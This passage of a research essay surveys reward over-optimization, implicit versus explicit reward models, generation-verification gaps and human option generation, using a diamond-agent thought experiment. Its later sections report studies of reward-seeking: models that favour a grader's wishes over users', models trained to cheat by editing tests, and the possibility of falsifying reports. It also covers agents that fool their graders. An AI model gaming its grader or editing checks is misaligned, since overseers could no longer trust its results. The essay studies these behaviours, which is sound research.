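Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. They assume that the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They then prove that no policy can gain more than

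```
σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2πM) } )
```

where K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between answers, and π (not the number 3.14) is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a typical prompt. M comparisons say something about at most 2M answers, so the data can do no better than identify the best of those. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model brings no more reliable improvement and leaves room to exploit errors.

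In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model defined true quality and labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 candidate answers each, using both best-of-n and the tilted distribution. The best true quality under either method grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of labeled pairs. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, though a plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0%. Improvement is slow under either fit, and by the square-root law, going from 600 labeled pairs to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

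The results measure average quality on ordinary prompts, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. *Embedded Agency* explains why such disasters may not show up in tests. When a system's own search produces the harmful plan, the plan appears only once the search is powerful enough to find it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and similar methods, which use no separate grader, also get worse when the policy moves far from the prior. It also cites a proof that a broad class of methods like best-of-n inevitably improves and then declines. That result must depend on the errors in the score as well as the method, since independent light-tailed errors cause no decline.

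### Wider search and worse mistakes

So far the agent has not controlled how widely it searches. Wei Dai raised this issue in response to Turner, describing a person's own planning. Considering more plans makes a person more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to be fooled by a terrible one. Dai thought a person could address this by deciding how many plans to consider and where to look, or by improving their judgment so that they can safely search more widely. But Dai asked whether someone who did both, and ended up considering a great many plans, would eventually count as a grader-optimizer.

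Turner said no, because the wide search would still be a side effect of pursuing something else. Such a person wouldn't particularly want to be given the plan they would rate highest. They might be curious about it, but they wouldn't want to carry it out just because of its rating.

Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, asked what a person could be improving their judgment towards, and suggested that an agent is loyal to some ideal standard that its evaluator tries to approximate. If someone asks the evaluator to rate the plan "search through a huge number of plans and carry out the one you rate highest", it can reason that some plans would get high ratings despite being bad by the ideal standard, so it gives this plan a low rating. It would also accept being replaced by a better evaluator. Dai found this tempting but objected that people don't know their ideal standard. They have only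 a record of decisions they regret and of other people's obvious mistakes, from which they can infer that their own judgment is fallible.

Turner thinks the ideal standard is unnecessary, because choosing what to think about next is also a decision, and an agent's values influence it like any other. A diamond-valuing agent can therefore avoid a line of thought that it expects to fool it, such as simulating hostile superintelligences that might talk it into a useless plan. Turner anticipates the objection that becoming smarter means considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse, and answers that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smarter" in a way that deludes it.

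The best-of-n figures show how this could work. Suppose two agents have the same plan generator and the same flawed score for individual plans. Each chooses how many plans to draw and knows that about one in a thousand would fool it, though it can't tell which. The agent that wants diamonds draws 15 plans and fools itself 1.5% of the time, while the agent that wants a high score draws as many as it can, because the average score keeps rising with more draws.

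Here the diamond-valuing agent only has to know roughly how often it makes mistakes and how bad they are, which is a much weaker requirement than having a grader that nothing can fool. It can even be quite wrong about this. If it thinks only one idea in 100,000 would fool it, it draws 27 plans, and its average true worth falls only from 1.97 to 1.95.

But that tolerance depends on the example, where no plan is better than synthesizing, so a wide search gains little. Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in the search brought one more diamond, while a rare mistake caused a large fixed loss. An agent that underestimated the danger by a factor of 100 would then draw about 100 times too many plans. An AI able to find extraordinary plans would be in this position, and it might make kinds of mistakes it had never encountered before.

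### When values choose the next prior

The formula with a fixed prior and score can't properly describe the agent that chooses its own search. It predicts that this agent will fool the score more often as β falls or as the agent gets more time to search, but the agent still stops at 15 draws when it gets more time.

This agent still scores the fooling plan at 8 and would carry it out if someone put it on the list. But someone who knew the prior and watched the agent as its computing power grew might conclude that it gives the plan a low score, because refusing to search for the plan keeps its probability small, just as a low score would. That implicit score would correctly describe the agent's choices as long as it ran its own search, but not when an outsider supplied the plans.

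The formula still works if we apply it twice. The first application chooses a way of searching, with a prior over the searches and predicted diamonds as the score. The second chooses a plan, using the prior that the chosen search supplies. Suppose the agent is equally inclined to draw 15 plans or 1,000. If it correctly predicts that these searches will yield 1.97 and 0.74 diamonds respectively, then at β = 0.1 it picks the wider search about once in 220,000 decisions. If it instead rates the searches by the scores their chosen plans will get, 2.08 and 5.79, it practically always picks the wider one.

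Turner's answer therefore identifies a real difference between the two designs that a single prior and a single score leave out. However, the same difficulty can arise one level up, because the agent may overrate a way of searching just as it may overrate a plan. For example, it might expect an outside adviser to help it find many diamonds, and the adviser might be very good at persuading it to adopt bad plans. The agent could consider how it chooses between ways of searching, but it has to start with some habit of thought that it didn't choose. Training produced that habit, so Shah's question about what selected the agent's plans applies to the habit too.

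The over-optimization experiments can't show whether AI systems make this kind of choice, because the engineers decided how many answers to draw or how small to make β. Researchers could test this by letting a model set the width of its own search, telling it that its grader occasionally makes large errors, and measuring whether it searches less.

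## How well a language model's implicit score works as a score

In theory, a policy trained on human judgments contains a score as good as that of a separate grader trained on the same judgments. Researchers can test this by training two copies of a language model on the same comparisons. They train one with DPO, which yields an implicit reward, and the other as an explicit reward model, which is the same network with a small extra layer that outputs a score. If generating and evaluating were the same ability, the two copies should judge new answers equally well.

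### Two scores from the same comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this test with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and with Mistral-7B. They trained on one of three collections of comparisons, then tested on new comparisons from the same collection and on five other collections. The explicit score was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of runs on the same collection and in over 90% on the others. The differences were modest, with the implicit score's accuracy lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

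The collections differed in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one experiment, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the prompts the same and changed which model wrote the answers. The implicit reward did worse both times.

The implicit score was also less useful for further training. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on comparisons labeled by GPT-4, had it write new answers, ranked them with one of the two scores, and trained it on the ranked answers. After two rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit score but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

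In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated changes in wording from changes in subject. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on comparisons about either general chat or mathematics. The table gives average accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
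| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit score did much better on new wording, but the implicit score did ten points better when models trained on chat were used to judge mathematics and code. Implicit scores therefore don't always generalize worse. Lin and colleagues may not have seen this reversal because they worked mostly with chat, instructions and summaries.

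Razin and colleagues showed the problem with wording clearly in a simpler experiment. They asked models whether they agreed with various statements, wrote four answers that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement, and trained the models to favor agreement. The explicit and implicit scores then both ranked these eight answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit score was still right every time, but the implicit score was right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the implicit scores of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

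On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55.4%, while four explicit reward models of similar size averaged 61.9% to 70.0%. This is a looser comparison because the models had different training data.

### Why wording affects an implicit score

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by calculating how one training step changes the score of an answer that isn't in the training data. A network represents a prompt and an answer as a list of numbers, h, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. If training adjusts only the last layer, a step on one comparison changes an explicit score by

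```
change in r(new) = c · ⟨ h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected) ⟩
```

where c is positive and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The score of the new answer rises if its list is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's, even if it shares no words with either.

An implicit score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose the diamond agent states its plan in one word, and a judge prefers "synthesize" to "mine". Training raises the logit for "synthesize" and lowers the logit for "mine", but leaves the logits for "manufacture" and "dig" unchanged. The implicit reward therefore keeps scoring those two words equally, however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, an implicit score's accuracy on unseen one-token answers stays at 50%. An explicit score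 can rank unseen answers correctly if the lists of numbers the model computes for them reflect their meaning.

For longer answers, the change in an implicit score is a sum over pairs of tokens, and a pair of different tokens can contribute with the wrong sign. Training can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same as the chosen one, as it did with the paraphrases of agreement. The calculation holds the lists fixed, but the same pattern appeared in the experiments, where the whole network was trained.

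Some researchers had proposed another explanation, that DPO has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. Its implicit reward judged 99.3% of new comparisons correctly, slightly better than the explicit score's 98.0%, but the model could not write any correct routes.

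This is possible because an implicit reward depends on the ratio of the policy's probability to the prior's. A policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without making correct answers more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as they are under the prior. Suppose the prior produces a correct route once in a trillion attempts, δ is 1 and β is 0.1. The implicit reward can then rank every correct route above every incorrect one, even though the policy writes a correct route only about once in 45 million attempts.

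### Why train a reward model first?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a separate reward model before training the policy, a step that DPO skips. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why this extra step helps, since the reward model and the new answers it scores can add no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the comparisons the model learned from.

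Under ideal conditions, where reward models can represent exactly the same scores as policies and training finds the exact optimum, fitting a reward model to comparisons and then optimizing a policy for it provably gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. This is because a policy's log-probabilities are themselves a score, and the optimal policy for that score is the original policy.

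Training with a reward model produced better summaries than applying DPO directly to human comparisons in an experiment by Swamy and colleagues. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimizer for both methods. The offline method applied DPO to the human comparisons. The online method had the model write 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model, and applied DPO to the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of training data. Online training also improved models that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

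Swamy and colleagues found evidence against five explanations, though they don't claim to have ruled them out completely:

- **New samples are valuable in themselves.** The reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons, so they add no information about what people want.
- **Online training stays closer to the original model.** Both methods used the same penalty, and the difference remained.
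- **More samples make the best policy easier to find.** Nearly tripling the training set with extra prompts barely improved the results.
- **Reward models benefit more from varied data.** Online training still helped when every summary in the original comparisons came from one model.
- **Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers.** They did, but they were already more accurate on familiar ones, so something else must explain the difference.

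The remaining explanation for why training a reward model and then running RL works better than offline DPO is that a good reward is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn that routes should reach the exit without passing through walls, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Training a reward model first therefore finds a simple reward, and RL then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

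This also explains why rewards and policies aren't equally easy to learn, even though the conversion between them is exact. Swamy and colleagues point out that DPO's token-level scores are soft Q-values, so learning them is as hard as learning the policy. In the diamond example, a reward model only has to learn four scores for finished plans, while the logit for staying in the office also depends on what the agent can do there.

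If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when evaluating is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which left little to plan. Online training then improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In a second test, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's. A reward model would have to store the human summaries to calculate this score, and a model that had them could copy them. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

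These were good tests because they could have shown the hypothesis to be wrong, but they covered only summarization. Swamy and colleagues also use the hypothesis to explain why implicit scores are less accurate. The Hamiltonian cycle result is evidence against that explanation, because the implicit score did well on a task where generating is much harder than checking. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating may explain why policies trained with the two methods differ in quality, but not that it explains how accurately the two scores rank answers.

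### What a model writes and what it endorses

People can also ask a language model whether an answer is correct. When a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, researchers say it has a generation–verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. In gaps about facts, recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. In computational gaps, checking a solution takes less work than finding it. In aesthetic gaps, a reader can appreciate Shakespeare without being able to write like him.

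To study the gap between recognizing and producing facts, researchers trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with enough training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. Further training on unrelated facts made the models much worse at producing the answers they had learned, but their ability to recognize those answers declined more slowly.

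When the researchers trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models stopped giving the old answer but still confirmed it when asked, along with the new one. A score based on how likely the model was to write each answer would presumably have rated the old answer very low. So the model's implicit and stated evaluations seem to have diverged after training that mainly changed what it wrote.

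Larger models have such gaps too. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. It did well at both tasks for facts with plenty of coverage, such as recent stock index prices, and the gap largely closed. Letting the model reason for longer made little difference.

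Models aren't always better at judging answers than at producing them. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap depends on the difficulty of the problem and the capabilities of the generator and verifier, and that models can make their answers worse when they try to correct them without outside feedback. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, finds that their ability to validate answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to produce them. But a model that is better at answering isn't always better at validating.

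Some apparent disagreement between a model's writing and its judging comes from how common an answer is. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model asked to name one will almost always choose helium. Rodriguez's *RankAlign* (2025) argued that generator (writing) and validator (judging) scores should line up across all candidate answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one must first correct for how common each answer is.

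They imagine a consistent speaker who gives only answers they believe to be correct, or, when asked for a wrong answer, only answers they believe to be wrong. Let V(y) be the probability the speaker assigns to answer y being correct, G(y) the probability of giving y when asked for a correct answer, and W(y) the probability of giving it when asked for a wrong one. Then

```
G(y) = V(y) · a(y)
W(y) = (1 − V(y)) · b(y)

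V(y) / (1 − V(y)) = [ G(y) / W(y) ] · [ b(y) / a(y) ]
```

where a(y) is how often the speaker says y, on average, when they believe it is correct, and b(y) is how often they say it when asked for a wrong answer and believe it is wrong. If y is about equally common in both cases, the last factor is close to 1 and log(G/W) measures how confident the speaker is that y is correct. This is an implicit reward with β = 1, and its prior is the same model asked for a wrong answer.

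Rodriguez and colleagues tested the implicit score on instructions such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. With the raw probabilities of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one 57.5% of the time. Using the model's probability of the answer when asked for a wrong one as the prior raised this to 64.5%, and using its probability of the answer with no question at all raised it to 81.0%. When the task was naming members of a category, the wrong-answer prior worked better than the no-question prior. The choice of prior therefore affects both what the recovered score measures and how useful it is.

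The correction didn't remove the disagreement. On the instructions, the correlation between the best generator score and the model's own verdicts was only 0.44. Training a model to make the two agree raised the correlation on a coding task from 0.22 to 0.76. But the tests used fixed sets of answers, so they don't show that the model would write better code.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's implicit reward with the verdicts it gave when asked to act as a judge. Over three rounds of training with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance. Part of the reason is that this model was a poor judge, with an accuracy of only about 50% on a standard benchmark. The two might agree much more often in a more capable model.

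### Improving a model with its own scores

There is also good evidence that implicit rewards are useful. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from two DPO-trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The researchers scored the answers with the implicit reward, minus a penalty for length, and used the best and worst, along with some comparisons from the models' earlier DPO training, for another round of DPO. After two rounds, the models' length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.7% to 20.7% and from 18.2% to 27.6%. Prompting the same models to act as judges instead brought smaller gains, to 14.1% and 21.8%.

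Chen and colleagues also found that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the model's own answers. An explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on far more data agreed on 65.6%. Lin and colleagues found the reverse. An implicit reward may have an advantage on its own model's text. But the pairs came from a dataset built by choosing the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards after the length penalty, so the test may have favored pairs where that score differed most.

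A model can improve by learning from a score it already contains if the first round of training didn't move it far enough towards the preferred answers. The second round applies the same score again, as when the diamond agent copied its tilted policy into its generator, so it also strengthens mistakes.

Chen and colleagues used a somewhat different procedure, but they needed a length penalty to guard against a similar problem. Without it, the preferred answers were on average about 1,000 characters longer than the rejected ones, and the model learned to write longer answers. They also saw no further improvement after three rounds.

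Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to make its implicit reward and its verdicts as a judge agree, and used only the pairs on which they did agree for further DPO. Over three rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 14.2% using the implicit reward alone, 10.7% using the judge alone and 15.9% using a separate reward model. Pairs on which the two scores agreed were also more likely to have the right label, which would not have been the case if the two scores were the same function.

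*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how a model trained only on whether complete solutions are correct can supply an implicit reward for each step, so people don't have to label the steps.

How much a model can improve itself depends on how well it can judge answers. According to *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model failed to improve by revising its answers, and small models often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. Models with at least 12 billion parameters came closer to the results of training with correct labels. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions as the cause of improvement. It predicts that progress slows as the gap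 shrinks, possibly before the gap reaches zero.

### Different mistakes, not fewer

These experiments support Turner's premise that a generator and a grader aren't interchangeable in practice. Two networks can start from the same weights, learn from the same comparisons and have the same ideal solution, yet score a paraphrase differently. Replacing a trained generator's bias with an explicit score fitted to the same data would therefore probably produce an agent that behaved differently in new situations, even if the bias and the score had matched on all the training data.

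That doesn't make either score safer. The accuracy figures are averages over ordinary pairs of answers, whereas Turner's argument is about rare plans that a score greatly overrates. None of these comparisons involved searching for such plans and checking which score overrated them more. An implicit score might be more likely to overrate a bad plan described in familiar, approved words, while an explicit score might rate that plan correctly but overrate a different one.

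Both scores are also learned from the same judgments. If the judges in the diamond example consistently preferred the plan that confuses them, an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained generator would both learn to favor it.

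## Experiments that separate generating from evaluating

Judges who reward the diamond agent for good plans might teach it to want diamonds, to want high scores, or just to repeat whatever scored well. Its choices during training wouldn't show which. In the exchange with Shah, Charles Foster suggested asking what an agent's choices ultimately depend on. His example was CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to collect a coin. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, the agent might come to care about the coin or about reaching that end, and nobody can tell which until someone moves the coin. Højmark and colleagues recall that an agent in a well-known experiment of this kind had learned to run right.

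Foster meant the agent's understanding of where the coin is, which may be wrong. An agent that values diamonds and is tricked into buying cubic zirconia still chose based on its beliefs about diamonds. An experimenter therefore has to change the agent's beliefs and see whether its choices change too. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a similar definition, which measures a computation's influence by how far it is "counterfactually responsible" for what an AI does.

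An experimenter can separate generating from evaluating by changing what the grader rewards without changing the valued thing, by changing which plans come to mind without changing the standard for judging them, or by letting the agent search for longer. Suppose three agents share the original diamond prior. The habit agent carries out the first plan it thinks of. The diamond agent thinks of three plans and picks the one it correctly expects to produce the most diamonds. The score agent thinks of three plans and picks the one it expects to score highest.

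| Change | Measured | Habit agent | Diamond agent | Score agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader starts giving mining 5 points | Chance of mining | 50% → 50% | 34% → 34% | 33% → 87% |
| Mining and synthesizing swap prior probabilities | Chance of mining | 50% → 30% | 34% → 12% | 33% → 12% |
| Each agent has time to think of 1,000 plans | Chance of fooling the score | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0% → 0% | 0.3% → 63% |

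A longer search reveals the score agent, and so does changing the grader, as long as the agent learns of the change. Changing what comes to mind affects all three agents, so it can't show whether an agent pursues diamonds or points, but it does show how much the generator determines before the agent compares options.

Shah described a case that is harder to classify. An agent that values diamonds finds a way to save energy in its factories that leaves some impurities in the stones, and it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Even a tiny saving matters a lot to the agent, so it has a reason to look for methods that only just qualify. Shah thought one could describe this as a search for errors in the agent's own concept of a diamond, and asked how it differed from a search for errors in a grader. These experiments wouldn't answer his question, because they require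 the experimenter to know already what the agent values.

### What comes to people's minds

Turner's argument relies heavily on how people think, so it matters whether people's values affect which options occur to them. Adam Bear and colleagues studied this in *What Comes to Mind?* (2020). They asked people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as hours of television in a day, and found that the answers combined what people thought was average with what they thought was ideal. In another experiment, they supplied both the statistics and the ideals, and the numbers that came to mind roughly followed the statistical distribution multiplied by an exponentiated measure of how good each number was. This is the formula for the tilted distribution, but here it describes how people generate options, before they choose one.

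Nine experiments by Morris and colleagues separated the value that brings an option to mind from the value people use to choose. In the first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Then they listed every food that had come to mind and rated each one for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited that evening.

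Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were rated above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% for suiting the evening. Of the foods people chose, 85% were rated above the midpoint for suiting the evening. In a statistical model that included both ratings, general liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did. Among the foods a person had considered, suitability strongly predicted the choice and general liking did not. The pattern was much the same when 90 people planned a meal for a friend on crutches, although they would not eat any of it themselves.

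Daniel Filan objected to Pope that things may come to mind because they are familiar, not because anyone values them. A result from Morris and colleagues helps answer this. They asked another 105 people how often they ate each food. Frequently eaten foods did come to mind more, but general liking was again about three times as strong a predictor.

The researchers also randomly assigned each month a value between 1 and 12 points, which people learned by making 132 choices between pairs of months. The participants then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, a task in which the old points were irrelevant. High-scoring months still came to mind more often in all three versions of the experiment (324, 373 and 326 people). The effect was small. In the first version, the fitted model implies that the odds of a 12-point month coming to mind were about 1.4 times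 those of a 1-point month. The old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose a month that had come to mind.

In a larger version with 1,787 people, months cost points for half of the participants, and in that half the old values had no clear effect. The finding may therefore hold only for values that people learn from gains. (The worst months in the earlier versions also came to mind slightly more than middling ones, perhaps because extremes are memorable.)

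Options that people had valued in the past came to mind even when they were looking for the opposite. In an experiment with 387 people, some named the meal they would most like someone to cook for them, and others named the meal they would least like. People looking for a meal they disliked were over six times as likely to think of one they liked as people looking for a meal they liked were to think of one they disliked. A similar experiment with months showed the same pattern, but the result was statistically significant in only one of its two rounds of data.

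Simulations by Morris and colleagues suggest why a mind might work this way. An agent has 1,025 units of time and 1,000 possible actions. Looking up an action's usual value takes no time, working out its value in the present situation takes 1 unit, and acting takes 25. An agent that works out every present value can act only once, while one that relies only on usual values can act 41 times but often acts badly. When usual and present values were imperfectly correlated, agents did best by working out the present values of the 2 to 12 actions with the highest usual values.

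Both sides of the dispute can use these results. The way people generate options reflects value, and one could write that value as a score. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* similarly argues that options carry an "evaluative load" from the start. For example, someone wondering what to do doesn't consider buying seven cans of tomatoes and then consider buying eight. But the score that brings options to mind differs from the one people use to choose between them, and combining the two into one would change what people do in some situations.

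For example, suppose Ruth loves steak, so she thinks of it first when planning dinner for a friend who doesn't eat meat. She rejects it and makes risotto. If her sister suggested just those two dishes, Ruth's general love of steak should make little difference to her choice. An agent with a neutral generator and a single combined score would still give steak extra credit for being a favorite. The two agents could therefore make the same dinners when planning on their own but choose differently when someone else supplies the options.

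The experiments give less support to the idea that a person's generator protects them. Value-child's values have shaped his thinking well, so he doesn't think of the blackboard scribbles. But the people in these experiments thought of unsuitable foods after surgery and of their own favorites when cooking for someone else, because their generators partly reflected what had been good before. The experimenters also didn't look for plans that exploit a flaw in a person's own standard, so the results don't show how rarely such plans come to mind. The results also depend on people's memories of what they had considered.

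### Options a network rarely tries

Researchers have more direct control over which options a neural network generates, because they choose the data it trains on before reinforcement learning begins. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that first learn from a corpus of decisions about opening chests. A key usually opens the chest, and a hammer is worth trying when the key fails. The models then practice and earn reward for good outcomes.

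When 1 in 23 decisions in the corpus showed the switch to the hammer, the model learned to switch in nine out of ten training runs with small groups of samples. Training closed 83% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. When the switch was too rare in the corpus, reinforcement learning cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The model hardly ever tried the hammer, so it got almost no reward for using it, while it kept earning reward for using the key and became more likely to choose it.

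In the formula, a penalty in the score can exactly replace a low prior, but the two have different effects when a model learns from its own attempts. Suppose an engineer moved the bias against the hammer into the score and gave the model a neutral generator. The ideal policy would be the same, but this model would try the hammer often enough to learn when it was useful. This supports Turner's premise that one can't freely exchange a generator's bias for a grader's. A low prior could also keep a bad habit from forming, since an agent that never tries to fool its judges can't be rewarded for doing so.

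The experiment also shows how reward can mix values with beliefs. Before reinforcement learning, models that had seen enough examples split their choices between the tools in the proportions found in their corpus, with an average error of less than two percentage points. Afterwards, they switched tools more often when switching increased their reward and less often when it didn't. They earned more reward, but their choices no longer matched the ideal belief about which tool would work.

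### What a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They decided against describing the grader in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognize a test. In one of their examples, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

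Instead, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, written as if the new belief were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models couldn't just copy the behavior.

Their first attempts changed the preferences of one party at a time and failed. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model might follow a grader's taste because it assumed that users shared it. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted style f and users wanted the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure was

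```
gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't
    − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't
```

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The experiments tested three style choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. The comparison was then repeated, replacing users with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favored the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the gap for the version meant to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that version than to the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

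They then tested four checkpoints from the o3 training run, with 36 fine-tuned copies of each. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training, whichever party it was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to every new belief. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

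The experiment in which o3 checkpoints could break a promise had the same design. The late checkpoint usually kept the promise when the documents described a leadership that wanted the task done and a grader that wanted honesty. It was therefore honest when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, even against the leadership's supposed wishes. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

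Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favor of the grader on one matter of style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

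These results are good evidence that training can make a model's choices depend on what its grader rewards, but they don't show why the model seeks the grader's approval. By the researchers' definition, a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification are both reward-seekers. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

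A replication by vigji (2026), *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup. They had to revise their own documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

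### When training favors thinking about the grader

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

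The tilted distribution gives a simple version of this result. Let T(x) be 1 if plan x has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let k = 1/β, so that a higher k means harder optimization. The derivative of log p*(x) with respect to k is r(x) minus the average score, and therefore

```
d/dk E[T] = E[T·r] − E[T]·E[r] = Cov(T, r)
```

where the averages E use the tilted distribution at the current k. A trait becomes more common if plans that have it score higher than average, even if the grader pays no attention to the trait itself. A trait that no plan has, or that every plan has, can't change.

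For example, staying in the office earns the diamond agent nothing in itself. Under the prior, the agent stays there 20% of the time, almost always to do nothing, so staying is associated with low scores. At β = 2 it stays only 13% of the time. But by then fooling the judges has become more common, and staying has begun to be associated with high scores. At β = 1 the agent stays 47% of the time. An engineer who watched only the early part of training would have predicted a further decline.

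*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* illustrates the same effect with a small simulated policy. Each action has a trait and a hidden quality, and the reward depends on the quality but not on the trait. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. A habit of thinking about the grader could spread in the same way, even if nobody rewarded the thought itself.

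*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning should select for reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes it more likely. A trick such as skipping difficult tests earns reward only on tasks that have tests to skip, whereas working out what the grader will reward can earn it on almost any task. If the same amount of training covers a hundred kinds of task instead of one, the model practices each narrow trick far less but the general strategy as much as before.

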